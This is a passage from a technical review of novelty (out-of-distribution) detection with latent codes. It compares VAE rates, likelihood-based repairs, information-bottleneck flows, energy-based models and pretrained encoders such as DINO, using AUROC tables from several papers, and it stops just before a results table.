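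To fix the failure, Choi and colleagues retrained the model with $\beta = 0.1$. The weaker penalty on the rate lets the encoder put more detail into the code, which improves the reconstructions and raises the rates. They report that this repaired detection, but they don't give AUROCs from before and after. If the results in their main table come from the retrained models, the fix was only partial, because a single model's likelihood still scored 42.3% on digits, against 87.1% for the rate.

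The rate also detected images altered to raise their likelihood, because the alteration mostly reduced the distortion. On these images, the likelihood's AUROC was 0% for the MNIST model and 0.1% for the Fashion-MNIST model, while the rate's was 100% for both. This is strong evidence that the rate and distortion carry different signals, but weaker evidence that the rate is robust, because the test didn't include images altered specifically to lower the rate.

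### Where the rate goes wrong

The rate has a complexity problem of its own. For any source $s$, the average rate splits in the same way as it did for the training data:

$$\mathbb{E}_s[R] = I_s(X;Z) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(q_s(z)\,\|\,m(z)\big),$$

where $q_s(z)$ is the distribution of the source's codes. The first term is the information the codes carry about which of the source's images they came from, and it is small when those images are all alike. Take a VAE whose marginal fits the training codes perfectly and whose average rate is 26 nats, as in the ordinary MNIST model. If a customer uploads the same novel image over and over, the first term is zero, and the second has to exceed 26 nats before the image's rate passes the familiar average.

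The encoder gives some novel images a distribution over codes that is close to the prior, so their rates are near zero. A better encoder may make this more likely, because the prior is the correct distribution for an image that gives no evidence about the code.

An encoder may also give a novel image a precise but wrong code. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato warn that a single trained encoder doesn't generalise to novel inputs and makes "confidently wrong" inferences about them. A small standard deviation raises the rate, so confidence alone wouldn't hide the image. The rate misses the image when the wrong code has the same mean and precision as the code of a typical garment. This is feature collapse, and no density model over the codes can then distinguish the image from the garment.

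Posterior collapse is a separate problem that starts in training. A dimension collapses when the encoder outputs a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every training image. The dimension then adds nothing to the rates of familiar images, and the decoder learns to ignore it. Nothing in training pushes the encoder to use it for novel images either. In the extreme case, the whole code collapses, as in the model with $\beta = 1.1$, which has an average rate of 0.0004 nats.

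Even a good code can have a poor reference distribution. Li, Wang and colleagues trained a VAE on clothing and plotted the codes of clothing, digits and random draws from the standard normal prior in two dimensions. The digits were easy to tell from the clothing but hard to tell from the random draws. A prior broad enough to cover both groups can't separate them. Two-dimensional plots distort distances, so this evidence is only suggestive, but the effect of changing the prior (described below) supports the same conclusion.

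Finally, the usual threshold flags only high rates. Suppose familiar rates are normally distributed with a mean of 26 nats and a standard deviation of 3, and novel rates have the same spread. A two-sided detector scores each image by $|R(x) - 26|$ instead:

| Mean rate of novel images (nats) | AUROC, high rates only | AUROC, distance from 26 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.5% | 99% |
| 26 | 50% | 50% |
| 30 | 82.7% | 71.4% |

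The two-sided score fixes the first case almost completely, but it loses 11 points in the last, where the ordinary rate already worked. Which score is better depends on which novel images arrive, and the builder doesn't know that in advance. Choi and colleagues used only an upper threshold.

### Repairs on the clothing and digits test

Researchers have tried to fix these problems at different stages. Some repairs change the code, some change the density model over the codes, and others change only the score. Several papers share one test, with a model trained on Fashion-MNIST and MNIST digits as the novelty. Their AUROCs, in per cent, were:

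| Repair | What it changes | Likelihood in the same paper | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc prior (Li, Wang and colleagues) | Density model over codes | 23.5 | 89.7 |
| Complexity correction (Li, Wang and colleagues) | Score | 23.5 | 34.1 |
| Both together | Density model and score | 23.5 | 99.2 |
| Likelihood regret (Xiao and colleagues) | Score | 20.1 | 98.8 |
| Ratio over higher layers (in Li, Wang and colleagues' tests) | Code and score | 23.5 | 98.4 |
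| Bayesian VAE (Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato) | Score, using several models | 55.7 | 92.1 |

The differences in the likelihood column are a reason not to compare repairs across papers. All three papers used a convolutional VAE on the same two datasets, yet the unrepaired score ranges from 20.1% to 55.7%. The score varies even within one paper, as Xiao and colleagues also plot a curve for the same test with an AUROC of 16.5%, which rises to 99.9% with their repair.

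All the repairs in the table start from the likelihood, and most of the repaired scores still include the distortion. The repairs show how to make a VAE a better detector, but they don't necessarily show that its code is good.

### A new density over the same codes

The post-hoc prior comes closest to testing the code. Li, Wang and colleagues train a VAE with a 200-dimensional code as usual, then freeze it and fit a second network to the codes of the training images. The fitted density $\hat q(z)$ replaces the standard normal in the rate:

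$$S(x) = D(x) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,\hat q(z)\big).$$

(Here, a higher score means a more novel input.) The encoder, the decoder and the distortion stay the same, so all of the gain on digits, from 23.5% to 89.7%, comes from measuring the same codes against a better reference than the standard prior. On this test, the codes already held useful information that the rate under the standard prior didn't capture.

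On colour photographs the gain is much smaller. For a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, the post-hoc prior raised the AUROC on house numbers from 24.9% to only 39.6%. Xiao and colleagues tested an earlier VAE score that combines the reconstruction error with the Mahalanobis distance between codes. It scored 87.7% at telling clothing from digits, but with CIFAR-10 as the training set it scored 27.9% on house numbers and 2.7% on handwritten digits. The reconstruction error may partly explain the low scores, and a Mahalanobis distance is a crude density model, so the codes may contain useful information that this score misses. But the 2019 comparison had no colour results for VAEs, and the ones here don't favour VAE codes.

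The complexity correction has the opposite pattern. It barely helped on digits but raised the score on house numbers to 87.8%. The method measures complexity by the number of components $n$ that a standard matrix approximation needs to reproduce the image to a given accuracy. With $n_0$ as the reference level for familiar images, the complexity measure is

$$C(x) = \begin{cases} n/n_0 & \text{if } n < n_0,\\ 2 - n/n_0 & \text{if } n \ge n_0.\end{cases}$$

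If $n_0$ is 20, $C(x)$ is 1 for an image that needs 20 components and 0.5 for an image that needs 10 or 30. The detector adds a multiple of $C(x)$ to the log-likelihood, so it rates images that are too simple or too complicated as more novel.

A one-sided correction can make some novel inputs harder to detect. One earlier method subtracts the size of an image's PNG file from the number of bits the model uses to encode the image. In Xiao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC on house numbers from 19.3% to 91.2% but lowered it on random noise from 100% to 3.2%, presumably because noise compresses so badly that the subtraction more than cancels its high bit count.

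With both repairs, Li, Wang and colleagues reached 94.5% on house numbers and matched the likelihood's score where that score was already nearly perfect. But with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the combination scored only 53.0% on traffic signs, up from 39.5%.

### Scores in which the likelihood cancels

Likelihood regret measures how far the encoder's code distribution for an image is from the best one for that image. The detector first computes the VAE's bound on the image's likelihood with the encoder's code distribution. It then freezes the decoder, adjusts the code distribution for this one image until the bound stops improving, and takes the improvement as the score. The improvement should be larger for a novel image than for one like the training data, for which the encoder's code distribution should already be close to the best one.

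The reason it works better than the likelihood becomes clear from the bound's exact gap. For any code distribution $q$,

$$\text{bound}(q) = \log p_\theta(x) - D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p_\theta(z \mid x)\big),$$

where $p_\theta(z \mid x)$ is the correct distribution over codes under the decoder. If $\hat q$ is the distribution after the adjustment, the regret is

$$\text{bound}(\hat q) - \text{bound}(q) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,p_\theta(z \mid x)\big) - D_{\text{KL}}\big(\hat q\,\|\,p_\theta(z \mid x)\big).$$

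The image's likelihood has cancelled, and most of the influence of its complexity goes with it. What remains is the encoder's avoidable error.

For the VAE trained on CIFAR-10, regret raised the AUROC from 19.3% to 87.5% on house numbers and from 25.8% to 97.4% on constant images. Its AUROC was only 71.4% on faces and 69.1% on scenes from LSUN, a large photograph collection. In Li, Wang and colleagues' replication, its AUROC on house numbers was only 34.9% when the training set was CIFAR-100. Regret also requires a separate optimisation for every image, whereas the rate requires a single pass through the encoder.

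Hierarchical VAEs allow a similar comparison without the optimisation. They have several layers of codes. The lower ones tend to hold local detail such as texture, and the higher ones hold more global features. Havtorn and colleagues introduced a score in 2021 that compares two bounds on the same image's likelihood. The full bound takes every layer's code from the encoder. The other, $\mathcal{L}^{>k}$, takes only the layers above $k$ from the encoder and lets the model generate the lower ones from them:

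$$\text{LLR}^{>k}(x) = \mathcal{L}(x) - \mathcal{L}^{>k}(x).$$

If the higher layers describe a sneaker well, the model can fill in plausible detail, and the second bound is nearly as good as the first. A digit may depend on the lower layers for accurate strokes, in which case replacing those layers makes the second bound much worse. As with regret, the image's own likelihood cancels.

Li, Wang and colleagues compared this ratio, and a 2022 version that adds connections to carry more information to the higher layers, with the likelihood of an ordinary VAE:

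| Trained on | Novel images | Likelihood | Ratio (2021) | Adaptive ratio (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 23.5 | 98.4 | 98.0 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 99.9 | 80.5 | 83.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 24.9 | 89.1 | 94.2 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 99.9 | 64.2 | 34.7 |

The ratios do very well where the likelihood fails, but much worse when the datasets are swapped. The likelihood's 99.9% in these reversed tests is partly luck, because the novel images there happen to be more complex than the familiar ones. A service can't choose whether its customers upload simple or complex images. The figures also come from a competing paper, whose authors had reason to emphasise the reversed tests.

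### Disagreement between several models

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato make a different use of the decoder's uncertainty. They draw many plausible sets of decoder weights instead of training a single one, and look at how far the resulting models disagree about an image. If $w_m$ is model $m$'s share of the total likelihood, the score is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_m w_m^2},$$

which works as a count of the models that matter. Five models that agree give a score of 5. If one of them holds 96% of the total and the others 1% each, the score is 1.08, and the detector treats the image as novel. The shares are very sensitive, since a difference of only 5 nats makes one model count about 148 times as much as another.

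One variant keeps a single encoder, and the other also draws several encoders to counter the confident mistakes described above. Several encoders helped slightly on digits, with 92.1% against 90.4%. When the models were trained on eight clothing classes and the other two were novel, the single encoder did slightly better, with 69.3% against 68.3%. The plain likelihood of a VAE trained without labels scored 56.5% on that test, so it barely distinguished new classes of clothing from familiar ones, as one would expect if the reconstruction code misses class differences.

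These AUROCs measure disagreement about images. The paper also ran a separate experiment in latent space, with 10,000 random points in place of encoded images. The authors labelled half of the points novel according to how much a group of classifiers disagreed about the images decoded from them. Their score beat both the distance from the prior's shell and the density of the training codes. But the points came from a Gaussian far wider than the prior, and none was the code of a real novel image, so we can't conclude from this whether the codes of digits would stand out.

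### Choosing and sizing the dimensions

The rate sums the contributions of all latent dimensions, including those that vary for reasons unrelated to novelty. Suppose novelty raises the combined rate of five dimensions by 3 nats, and each dimension's rate varies independently between images with a standard deviation of 0.5. Summing only those five gives an AUROC of 97.1%. Adding 25 more that don't respond to novelty lowers it to 78.1%, because their variation makes the 3-nat increase harder to detect.

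*Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab et al., 2021) tested this kind of selection on scenes from a driving simulator. The method kept the dimensions whose rates varied most between scenes with different amounts of rain or brightness, so it needs labels for those conditions. With $\beta = 1$, using five selected dimensions instead of all 30 raised the F1 score (which combines missed detections and false alarms) from 85.9% to 95.8%. It also cut detection time from 379 to 75 milliseconds.

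Selection changes only the score, and it lowered the detector's lowest sensitivity to any one condition from 73% to 63%. A search over $\beta$ and the code size, which does change the code, led to $\beta = 1.4$ and raised that figure to 96%, with an F1 score of 97.0%. The authors attribute the improvement to disentanglement, meaning that each dimension follows a single feature such as rain, but the chosen model scored only 0.0018 on their own measure of it, which runs from 0 to 1. They also say that the informative dimensions have a mean near 0 and a variance near 1, but under the rate formula those would be the collapsed dimensions. The detector accumulates evidence over 20 consecutive frames, so its results aren't comparable with AUROCs for single images.

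Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs*, change the code itself by dividing a fixed number of dimensions between the layers of a hierarchical VAE. Each layer has $r$ times as many dimensions as the one below it. With $b$ dimensions and $N$ layers, layer $i$ gets

$$l_i = b\,\frac{(1-r)\,r^{\,i-1}}{1-r^N}.$$

For 32 dimensions, three layers and $r = 0.75$, this gives 14, 10 and 8 dimensions after rounding. With $r = 0.1$, nearly all the dimensions go to the lowest layer and almost none to the highest.

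They trained models with four values of $r$ and scored them with the likelihood ratio. The best value was 0.75 for Fashion-MNIST, 0.5 for MNIST and 0.25 for CIFAR-10, and $r = 0.1$ gave the weakest detection. They chose each best value using the same novel datasets on which they report its results, so the gains are probably somewhat optimistic.

The measurements of the highest layer are more informative than the winning ratios. On CIFAR-10, this layer held much more information about the image as $r$ rose, but detection was best at $r = 0.25$ and got worse as the layer held more. The paper's tentative explanation is that the extra information was noise and irrelevant detail. A richer generative code made a worse detector here, even though the score and the total number of dimensions stayed the same.

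## What happens when only the training objective changes?

When only the loss changes, a network trained only to model the data detects novel images better on average than one trained only to predict labels, but not for every kind of image. The 2019 comparison couldn't show this because its VAE and VIB also had different encoders and code marginals. In *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*, Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020) trained one network design on CIFAR-10, using a weight $\gamma$ to vary the loss from pure data modelling to pure classification. The average AUROC was 74.5% with pure data modelling and 61.3% with pure classification. On photographs with new content but familiar image statistics, every setting they report stayed close to chance.

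### One network, two loss terms

Their model, the IB-INN (an invertible neural network trained with an information bottleneck loss), maps the 3,072 colour values of an image to a code of 3,072 numbers. Like Glow, the network is invertible, so it can also turn the code back into the image. Its code marginal, however, is a mixture with one Gaussian for each class:

$$q(z \mid y) = \mathcal{N}(\mu_y, \mathbb{I}), \qquad q(z) = \sum_y p(y)\,q(z \mid y).$$

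The network learns the class means $\mu_y$ together with its other weights. From this mixture one can compute both the density of an image and the probability of each class:

$$\log q(x) = \log q(z) + \log\left|\det J(x)\right|, \qquad q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y)\,q(z \mid y)}{q(z)}.$$

Here $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the map, and its determinant measures how much the network stretches the space around $x$. Apart from an overall scale factor, the loss is

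$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{3072}\,\mathbb{E}[-\log q(x)] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[-\log q(y \mid x)].$$

With $\gamma = 0$ the network is trained only to model the data, and as $\gamma$ approaches infinity it is trained only to classify. At $\gamma = 1$, one nat of label error counts as much in the training objective as 3,072 nats of image likelihood.

Classification needs this heavy weighting of the label term. With $\gamma = 1/3072$, the two terms add up to the usual loss of a class-conditional generative model. The image term, at about 10,000 nats, is then much larger than the label term, so training does little to separate the classes. Ardizzone and colleagues trained such a model, and it misclassified 61.8% of test images. Its average detection score was 73.9%, almost the same as for a model trained without labels.

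### Detection scores on CIFAR-10

The detector is the two-sided typicality test described earlier, applied to the log-likelihoods of single images. Three of the four novel sets keep the CIFAR-10 classes and change their appearance, by rotating the colours, adding faint noise or replacing the photographs with coloured line drawings of the same kinds of object. The fourth consists of ImageNet photographs shrunk to the size of CIFAR-10 images. The AUROCs and other measures were:

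| | Data term only ($\gamma = 0$) | Both terms ($\gamma = 1$) | Label term only ($\gamma \to \infty$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated colours | 70.7% | 78.8% | 57.0% |
| Drawings | 85.7% | 67.3% | 90.3% |
| Added noise | 91.1% | 77.2% | 50.2% |
| Downscaled ImageNet | 55.8% | 54.6% | 54.4% |
| Published average | 74.5% | 68.8% | 61.3% |
| Classification error | none | 10.3% | 8.7% |
| Bits per colour value | 4.80 | 5.25 | 17.27 |

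The published averages are geometric means. Ordinary means are slightly higher, at 75.8%, 69.5% and 63.0%, and have the same order.

Most of the generative advantage comes from the noise test, as it did in 2019. Without that test, the ordinary mean is 70.7% at the generative extreme and 67.2% at the classification extreme, so the gap shrinks from 12.9 points to 3.5. The classification loss does better on drawings, and its lead there is wider in the CIFAR-100 results below.

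Rotated colours were easiest to detect at $\gamma = 1$ and drawings were hardest to detect there, so detection does not simply decline as $\gamma$ rises. The table has no error bars, so some of these differences may be variation between training runs.

Ardizzone and colleagues consider $\gamma = 1$ the best compromise, mainly because the model's class probabilities are more reliable there. An ordinary residual network of the same size had an error of 6.5%, so the invertible design adds about two percentage points of error even when it trains only on labels. Setting $\gamma = 1$ adds another 1.6 points. Someone who wants both a good classifier and a good detector might do better with two separate networks, which the combined model was supposed to avoid.

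Under the stricter semantic definition of novelty, only the ImageNet row matters, and there the objective makes almost no difference. (Even that test is imperfect, because ImageNet contains many dogs and birds, which are CIFAR-10 classes.) Repeating the experiment on CIFAR-100 gave the same pattern:

| Novel images | Data term only | $\gamma = 0.1$ | Label term only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated colours | 63.4% | 66.5% | 48.0% |
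| Drawings | 87.5% | 78.9% | 99.4% |
| Added noise | 85.1% | 81.7% | 49.2% |
| Downscaled ImageNet | 51.0% | 50.8% | 49.2% |

A stronger generative model may do better on the ImageNet test. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) reports results for the single-image typicality test with diffusion models. The model trained on CIFAR-10 detected small ImageNet photographs with an AUROC of 74.4%. With the datasets swapped, the AUROC was 41.4%, so the good result may reflect a difference in complexity between the datasets more than the new content of the ImageNet photographs.

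### Why detection falls although the code loses nothing

By the data-processing argument, a code can lower the best achievable detection performance only by losing information. An invertible code loses none at any $\gamma$, so an ideal detector would do equally well on all the codes in the table. The decline must therefore come from how the codes are arranged and how well the density model fits them.

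Ardizzone and colleagues add a little noise to each image before encoding it, because otherwise the mutual information between an image and its code would be infinite and the bottleneck loss undefined. An invertible map can't change the mutual information between the clean image and the noisy one, although they describe training as encouraging the network to amplify the noise, which would make the original image harder to recover. The quantity they minimise is an upper bound on that information, and the excess measures how badly the model's density fits the data. Since the noise has the same size at every $\gamma$, it can't explain the differences between settings.

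The label term does not train the network to produce codes that fit the density model. In any direction where all the class means coincide, the Gaussian factors cancel out of $q(y \mid x)$, so the network can stretch or squeeze the codes along that direction without changing its predictions.

Suppose each image consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and only $x_1$ affects the class. Both have a standard normal distribution among familiar images, while a novel image has an ordinary $x_1$ but $x_2 = 5$. A detector flags codes that have low density under a standard normal in both dimensions. If the encoder leaves both numbers unchanged, the detector's AUROC is nearly 100%. An encoder that multiplies $x_2$ by 0.01 allows equally good classification, but it moves the novel image to 0.05 in the second dimension. That value is ordinary under a standard normal, and variation in the first dimension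 hides it, so the AUROC falls to about 50%. Multiplying the second dimension by 100 would restore detection. Fitting a density model to the rescaled familiar codes would too, because the novel image would again be five standard deviations from the mean in that dimension.

The data term prevents such a squeeze. If the encoder scales $x_2$ by $c$, the average loss from that dimension is, apart from a constant,

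$$\frac{c^2}{2} - \ln c,$$

which is smallest at $c = 1$. Scaling by 0.01 adds 4.1 nats, while the label term adds nothing.

In the last row of the CIFAR-10 table, the classification-only model needs 12.47 more bits per colour value than the purely generative one, or about 38,000 more bits per image. The entropy of the images is the same for every model, so this difference comes entirely from how well the densities fit. The mixture clearly describes the classification-only model's codes very badly, but we can't tell from this difference whether the network squeezed the codes or spread them too widely.

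The 61.3% score therefore comes from a density that was never trained. A new density model fitted to the frozen codes might recover much of the loss, as the post-hoc prior did for a VAE trained on clothing, so the result doesn't show that classification codes are bad for detection in general. Ardizzone and colleagues don't report that test, but their experiment shows that a classifier can become a worse detector without discarding any information. The one-pixel argument of Choi and colleagues therefore isn't needed to explain every such failure. Ordinary classifiers aren't invertible, so they may suffer from both lost information and an untrained density.

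### The missing VIB score

The experiment included a VIB with a classification error of 6.8%, but the table has no detection score for it because Ardizzone and colleagues used only the likelihood for detection, and a VIB has no density over images. They also didn't compute the VIB's rate. The IB-INN, like Glow, has no rate comparable to a VAE's, so the experiment can't show whether a VIB's rate or a VAE's is the better detection score.

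For the VIB they report only how much its prediction entropy rises on novel images. The same measure is available for the other classifiers:

| Rise in average entropy | IB-INN, $\gamma = 1$ | IB-INN, label term only | VIB | Residual network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated colours | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Drawings | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Added noise | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Downscaled ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

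In every column, the entropy rises most on the ImageNet photographs, which the likelihood could hardly detect. The networks' class probabilities evidently change in response to new content. Gondkar and colleagues found a similar difference between what the rate and the entropy detect. A rise in average entropy doesn't guarantee a high AUROC, though, because large changes on a few images could produce it while most of the others go undetected.

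### The same experiment on ImageNet

The same four researchers then built a larger version for full-size ImageNet photographs. Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, matched the layout of their invertible network to a standard ResNet-50 as far as they could and varied the weight on the label term, which they call $\beta$. Their novel images were ImageNet's own validation photographs with 15 kinds of corruption. The detector again used the likelihood in both directions, with thresholds that cut equal shares from the two tails of the training distribution. Averaged by kind of corruption, the AUROCs were:

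| Corruption | $\beta = 0$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 8$ | $\beta = 32$ | $\beta \to \infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (three kinds) | 95.7% | 96.4% | 91.7% | 82.4% | 41.5% |
| Blur (four kinds) | 90.8% | 88.1% | 64.3% | 49.1% | 45.8% |
| Fog, reduced contrast | 95.8% | 96.8% | 79.5% | 57.8% | 42.3% |
| Warping, pixelation, JPEG compression | 64.9% | 59.3% | 55.8% | 48.7% | 49.0% |
| Snow, frost, brightness | 42.0% | 40.6% | 43.1% | 44.3% | 41.4% |
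| All fifteen | 77.5% | 75.6% | 65.9% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| Classification accuracy | none | 67.3% | 74.6% | 76.2% | 76.3% |

(The paper gives an average of 67.9% for $\beta = 1$, but its fifteen scores average 75.6%, which also fits the trend.)

Here the average falls steadily across eight trained models as the label term gains weight, by 33 points in total. This is much stronger evidence than the three settings on CIFAR-10 provide. The study shows that data modelling makes the likelihood sensitive to changes in image statistics, but it does not test semantic novelty, because no corruption introduces a new class.

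Snow and brightness, however, scored below 50% at every $\beta$. With a two-sided test, such a score means that the altered photographs tend to have more typical likelihoods than the untouched ones. Mackowiak and colleagues also found that an attacker can exploit this. When they altered photographs to fool both the classifier and the detector, the results had visibly lower contrast, which raises the likelihood and offsets the drop caused by the added perturbation. The $\beta = 1$ model still detected many of these attacks, while the weaker detectors fell well below chance.

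Measuring which pixels affect the code suggests why the generative networks detect noise and blur. For $\beta$ of 4 or less, each position in the final layer responded mainly to a patch about 64 pixels wide in a 224-pixel-wide image, about as narrow as the design allows. Networks with a higher $\beta$ responded to wider areas. Mackowiak and colleagues suggest that local detail matters more for likelihood than long-range structure. A detector built on local detail would have trouble distinguishing a new animal from a familiar one with similar fur.

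The recommended setting, $\beta = 2$, had an average AUROC of 73.6% and an accuracy of 71.7%, compared with an accuracy of 77.4% for the ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 also classified the corrupted photographs most accurately, so detecting corruption didn't help the network classify them.

### Adding labels to an energy-based model

A 2021 experiment started from the generative end and reached a less favourable verdict on purely generative training. Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), in *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, used networks that assign each input an energy, a number that is low for probable inputs. To add labels, they followed *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019), which reads a density from a classifier's raw class outputs $f_y(x)$:

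$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}, \qquad p(x) \propto \sum_y e^{f_y(x)}.$$

Adding 10 to every output leaves the class probabilities unchanged and raises the log-density by 10 nats. A classification loss alone therefore leaves the density largely undetermined, as in the IB-INN. Elflein and colleagues trained the density in three different ways, with and without a classification term, and measured detection by average precision. The relative changes from adding labels were:

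| Trained on | Natural novel images | Noise, constant and badly scaled images |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | +34% to +51% | −20% to +3% |
| CIFAR-10 | −11% to +7% | −28% to −3% |

Labels made the models much better at telling clothing from digits and letters, but mostly worse at detecting noise and other artificial inputs. Both results agree with the 2019 comparison of models trained on clothing. On CIFAR-10, labels made little consistent difference. The paper's headline average gain of 29.6% on natural inputs doesn't show this difference between the clothing and CIFAR-10 results, and it also includes two datasets of tabular measurements.

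They attribute the losses on artificial inputs to the density the model assigns to points far from the training data. This density rose as the classification term gained weight, and noise lies further from the training data than natural photographs do.

They also ran an experiment close to the test missing from the IB-INN study. They trained an ordinary classifier, stored its codes and fitted energy-based models to them. On CIFAR-10, where adding labels to the joint loss had barely helped, these models improved detection of natural images by 49% to 54% over the same models fitted to pixels. Classification codes can thus support good detection once a density model is trained on them. The classifier wasn't invertible, so the gain may come partly from discarding detail that interferes with density estimation.

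### Newer controlled comparisons

Recent work has improved the method but has mostly used it to answer other questions. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained eleven energy-based classifiers with the same architecture, with objectives ranging from purely discriminative to purely generative. They rescaled the generative term during training so that its gradients matched those of the classification term, which makes the mixing weight easier to interpret than $\gamma$ or $\beta$. On six benchmarks of agreement with human vision, including judgements of gloss and reliance on shape over texture, the best model always lay between the extremes. Those benchmarks don't require a model to flag novel inputs, so the result can't be carried over to detection.

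*A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) measured detection with the same ResNet-18 trained under four losses. Ordinary cross-entropy gave the most consistent AUROCs for near and far novelty, but all four losses use labels. For generative training, *Learning Through Energy Refinement and Manifold Projection* (2026) reports that detection and image quality often peaked at different stages. Even with a fixed objective, stopping training when the images look best may therefore miss the best detector.

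No study since 2020 seems to have varied the training objective within one network and scored its latent codes on held-out classes. The eleven models of Chang Ortega and colleagues would suit such a test if someone fitted the same kind of density to each model's codes.

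## Do large pretrained encoders show the same pattern?

Large pretrained encoders don't show a clear advantage for generative codes. Some image encoders trained without class labels detect novel images better than a supervised encoder, but most of the detailed evidence concerns DINO, a family of encoders that aren't trained to reconstruct images or model their probability. Language models are trained generatively, and their codes detect novel text well, but the main comparison doesn't include a classifier of similar size.

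The setting has also changed since 2019, when Choi and colleagues trained each encoder only on the familiar data. Today a developer can download an encoder trained on millions of varied images, freeze its weights and fit a small detector only to its codes for the familiar data. The encoder's training images may already include many of the "novel" inputs.

### Distances between codes

Most pretrained encoders are deterministic and map each input to a single code, so they have no rate in the usual sense. Detectors instead measure how far a new code lies from the codes of familiar inputs. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the $k$-th nearest training code. The Mahalanobis score fits one Gaussian to the training codes, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and measures distance from the mean relative to the spread in each direction:

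$$S(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

If the familiar data has labels, the detector can fit a mean for each class and one shared covariance, then use the smallest distance to any class mean. The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts $S(z)$ from this distance.

The Mahalanobis score is closely related to the rate. If a stochastic encoder gave every input the same spread around its mean code $z$, and the code marginal were the Gaussian above, the rate would be

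$$R(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}S(z) + \text{constant},$$

and the two scores would rank all inputs identically.

Suppose four shirts have the codes (−5, 0), (−3, 0), (−4, 1) and (−4, −1), and four shoes form the same pattern around (4, 0). The overall variance is 16.5 horizontally and 0.5 vertically, while the variance within each class is 0.5 in both directions. For three new inputs, the scores are:

| New input | Code | Nearest neighbour ($k=1$) | Mahalanobis, one Gaussian | Mahalanobis, by class | Relative Mahalanobis |
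|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | (−4, 0) | 1 | 0.97 | 0 | −0.97 |
| Digit between the classes | (0, 0) | 3 | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| Digit above the shoes | (4, 3) | 2 | 18.97 | 18 | −0.97 |

The single Gaussian misses the digit between the classes because its mean lies in that gap, and a rate with a single-Gaussian marginal would miss it for the same reason. The relative score detects that digit but doesn't separate the digit above the shoes from a shirt. The digit above the shoes is unusual both for every class and for the dataset as a whole, so the two terms cancel in the subtraction.

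The length of the codes also affects detection. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) first scales every code to length 1, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). On three pretrained image encoders, this scaling consistently improved the Mahalanobis score and put it ahead of the nearest-neighbour score. An encoder can therefore look like a poor detector only because the score handles code lengths badly.

A large latent distance doesn't mean that a classifier will fail. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained small classifiers on simulated radar images with heavy artificial noise. They set the nearest-neighbour threshold to flag 1% of these noisy images, then tested the same kind of images without the noise. Across four networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the detector flagged between 48% and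 92% of the clean images, although classification accuracy stayed high. Public encoders usually come from a single training run, so detection rates measured on them may also depend on the random starting weights.

### What the encoders learn to predict

Four kinds of training are common for large image encoders:

| Training | Example | What the network predicts | Source of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
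| Supervised classification | ViT | The class of an image | Human labels |
| Image–text matching | CLIP | Which caption belongs to an image | Captions |
| Self-distillation | DINO | A second network's output for another view of the image | An averaged copy of the network itself |
| Masked reconstruction | MAE | The hidden parts of an image | The image |

Only masked reconstruction is a generative objective in the sense used so far. A masked autoencoder (MAE) hides a random set $M$ of image patches, encodes the visible ones and minimises the squared error on the rest:

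$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MAE}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M}\left\|x_i - \hat{x}_i\right\|^2\right].$$

Squared error is, up to constants, the negative log-probability under a Gaussian of fixed width, so minimizing it fits a model of the hidden pixels given the visible ones.

CLIP's objective is closer to classification. For an image with code $z_i$ and a batch of captions with codes $t_j$, the image half of the loss is

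$$-\log\frac{\exp(z_i \cdot t_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_i \cdot t_j/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature. This is the usual classification loss with captions in place of classes. A caption such as "a Scottish Fold on a sofa" contains the label that a cat classifier would need, and often more, so CLIP isn't an example of learning without labels.

DINO uses no labels or captions, but its loss also has the form of classification. One network, the student, is trained to match the output probabilities of a slowly updated copy, the teacher, when the two are given different crops of an image. The loss is a cross-entropy over unnamed categories that the networks develop during training. The student can discard whatever differs between the crops, whereas a reconstruction loss would penalise it for losing that detail. A good result for DINO is therefore evidence for learning without human labels,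 but not for learning by reconstruction.

### DINO and supervised training under one protocol

In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested three generations of DINO and a supervised vision transformer (ViT). They froze each encoder and fitted two detectors to the codes of unlabelled familiar images, one using the single-Gaussian Mahalanobis score and the other a small diffusion model. In the tests with small images, they reduced every image to the same low resolution before enlarging it for the encoder, so that sharpness wouldn't reveal its source.

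With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and base-size encoders, the AUROCs in per cent were:

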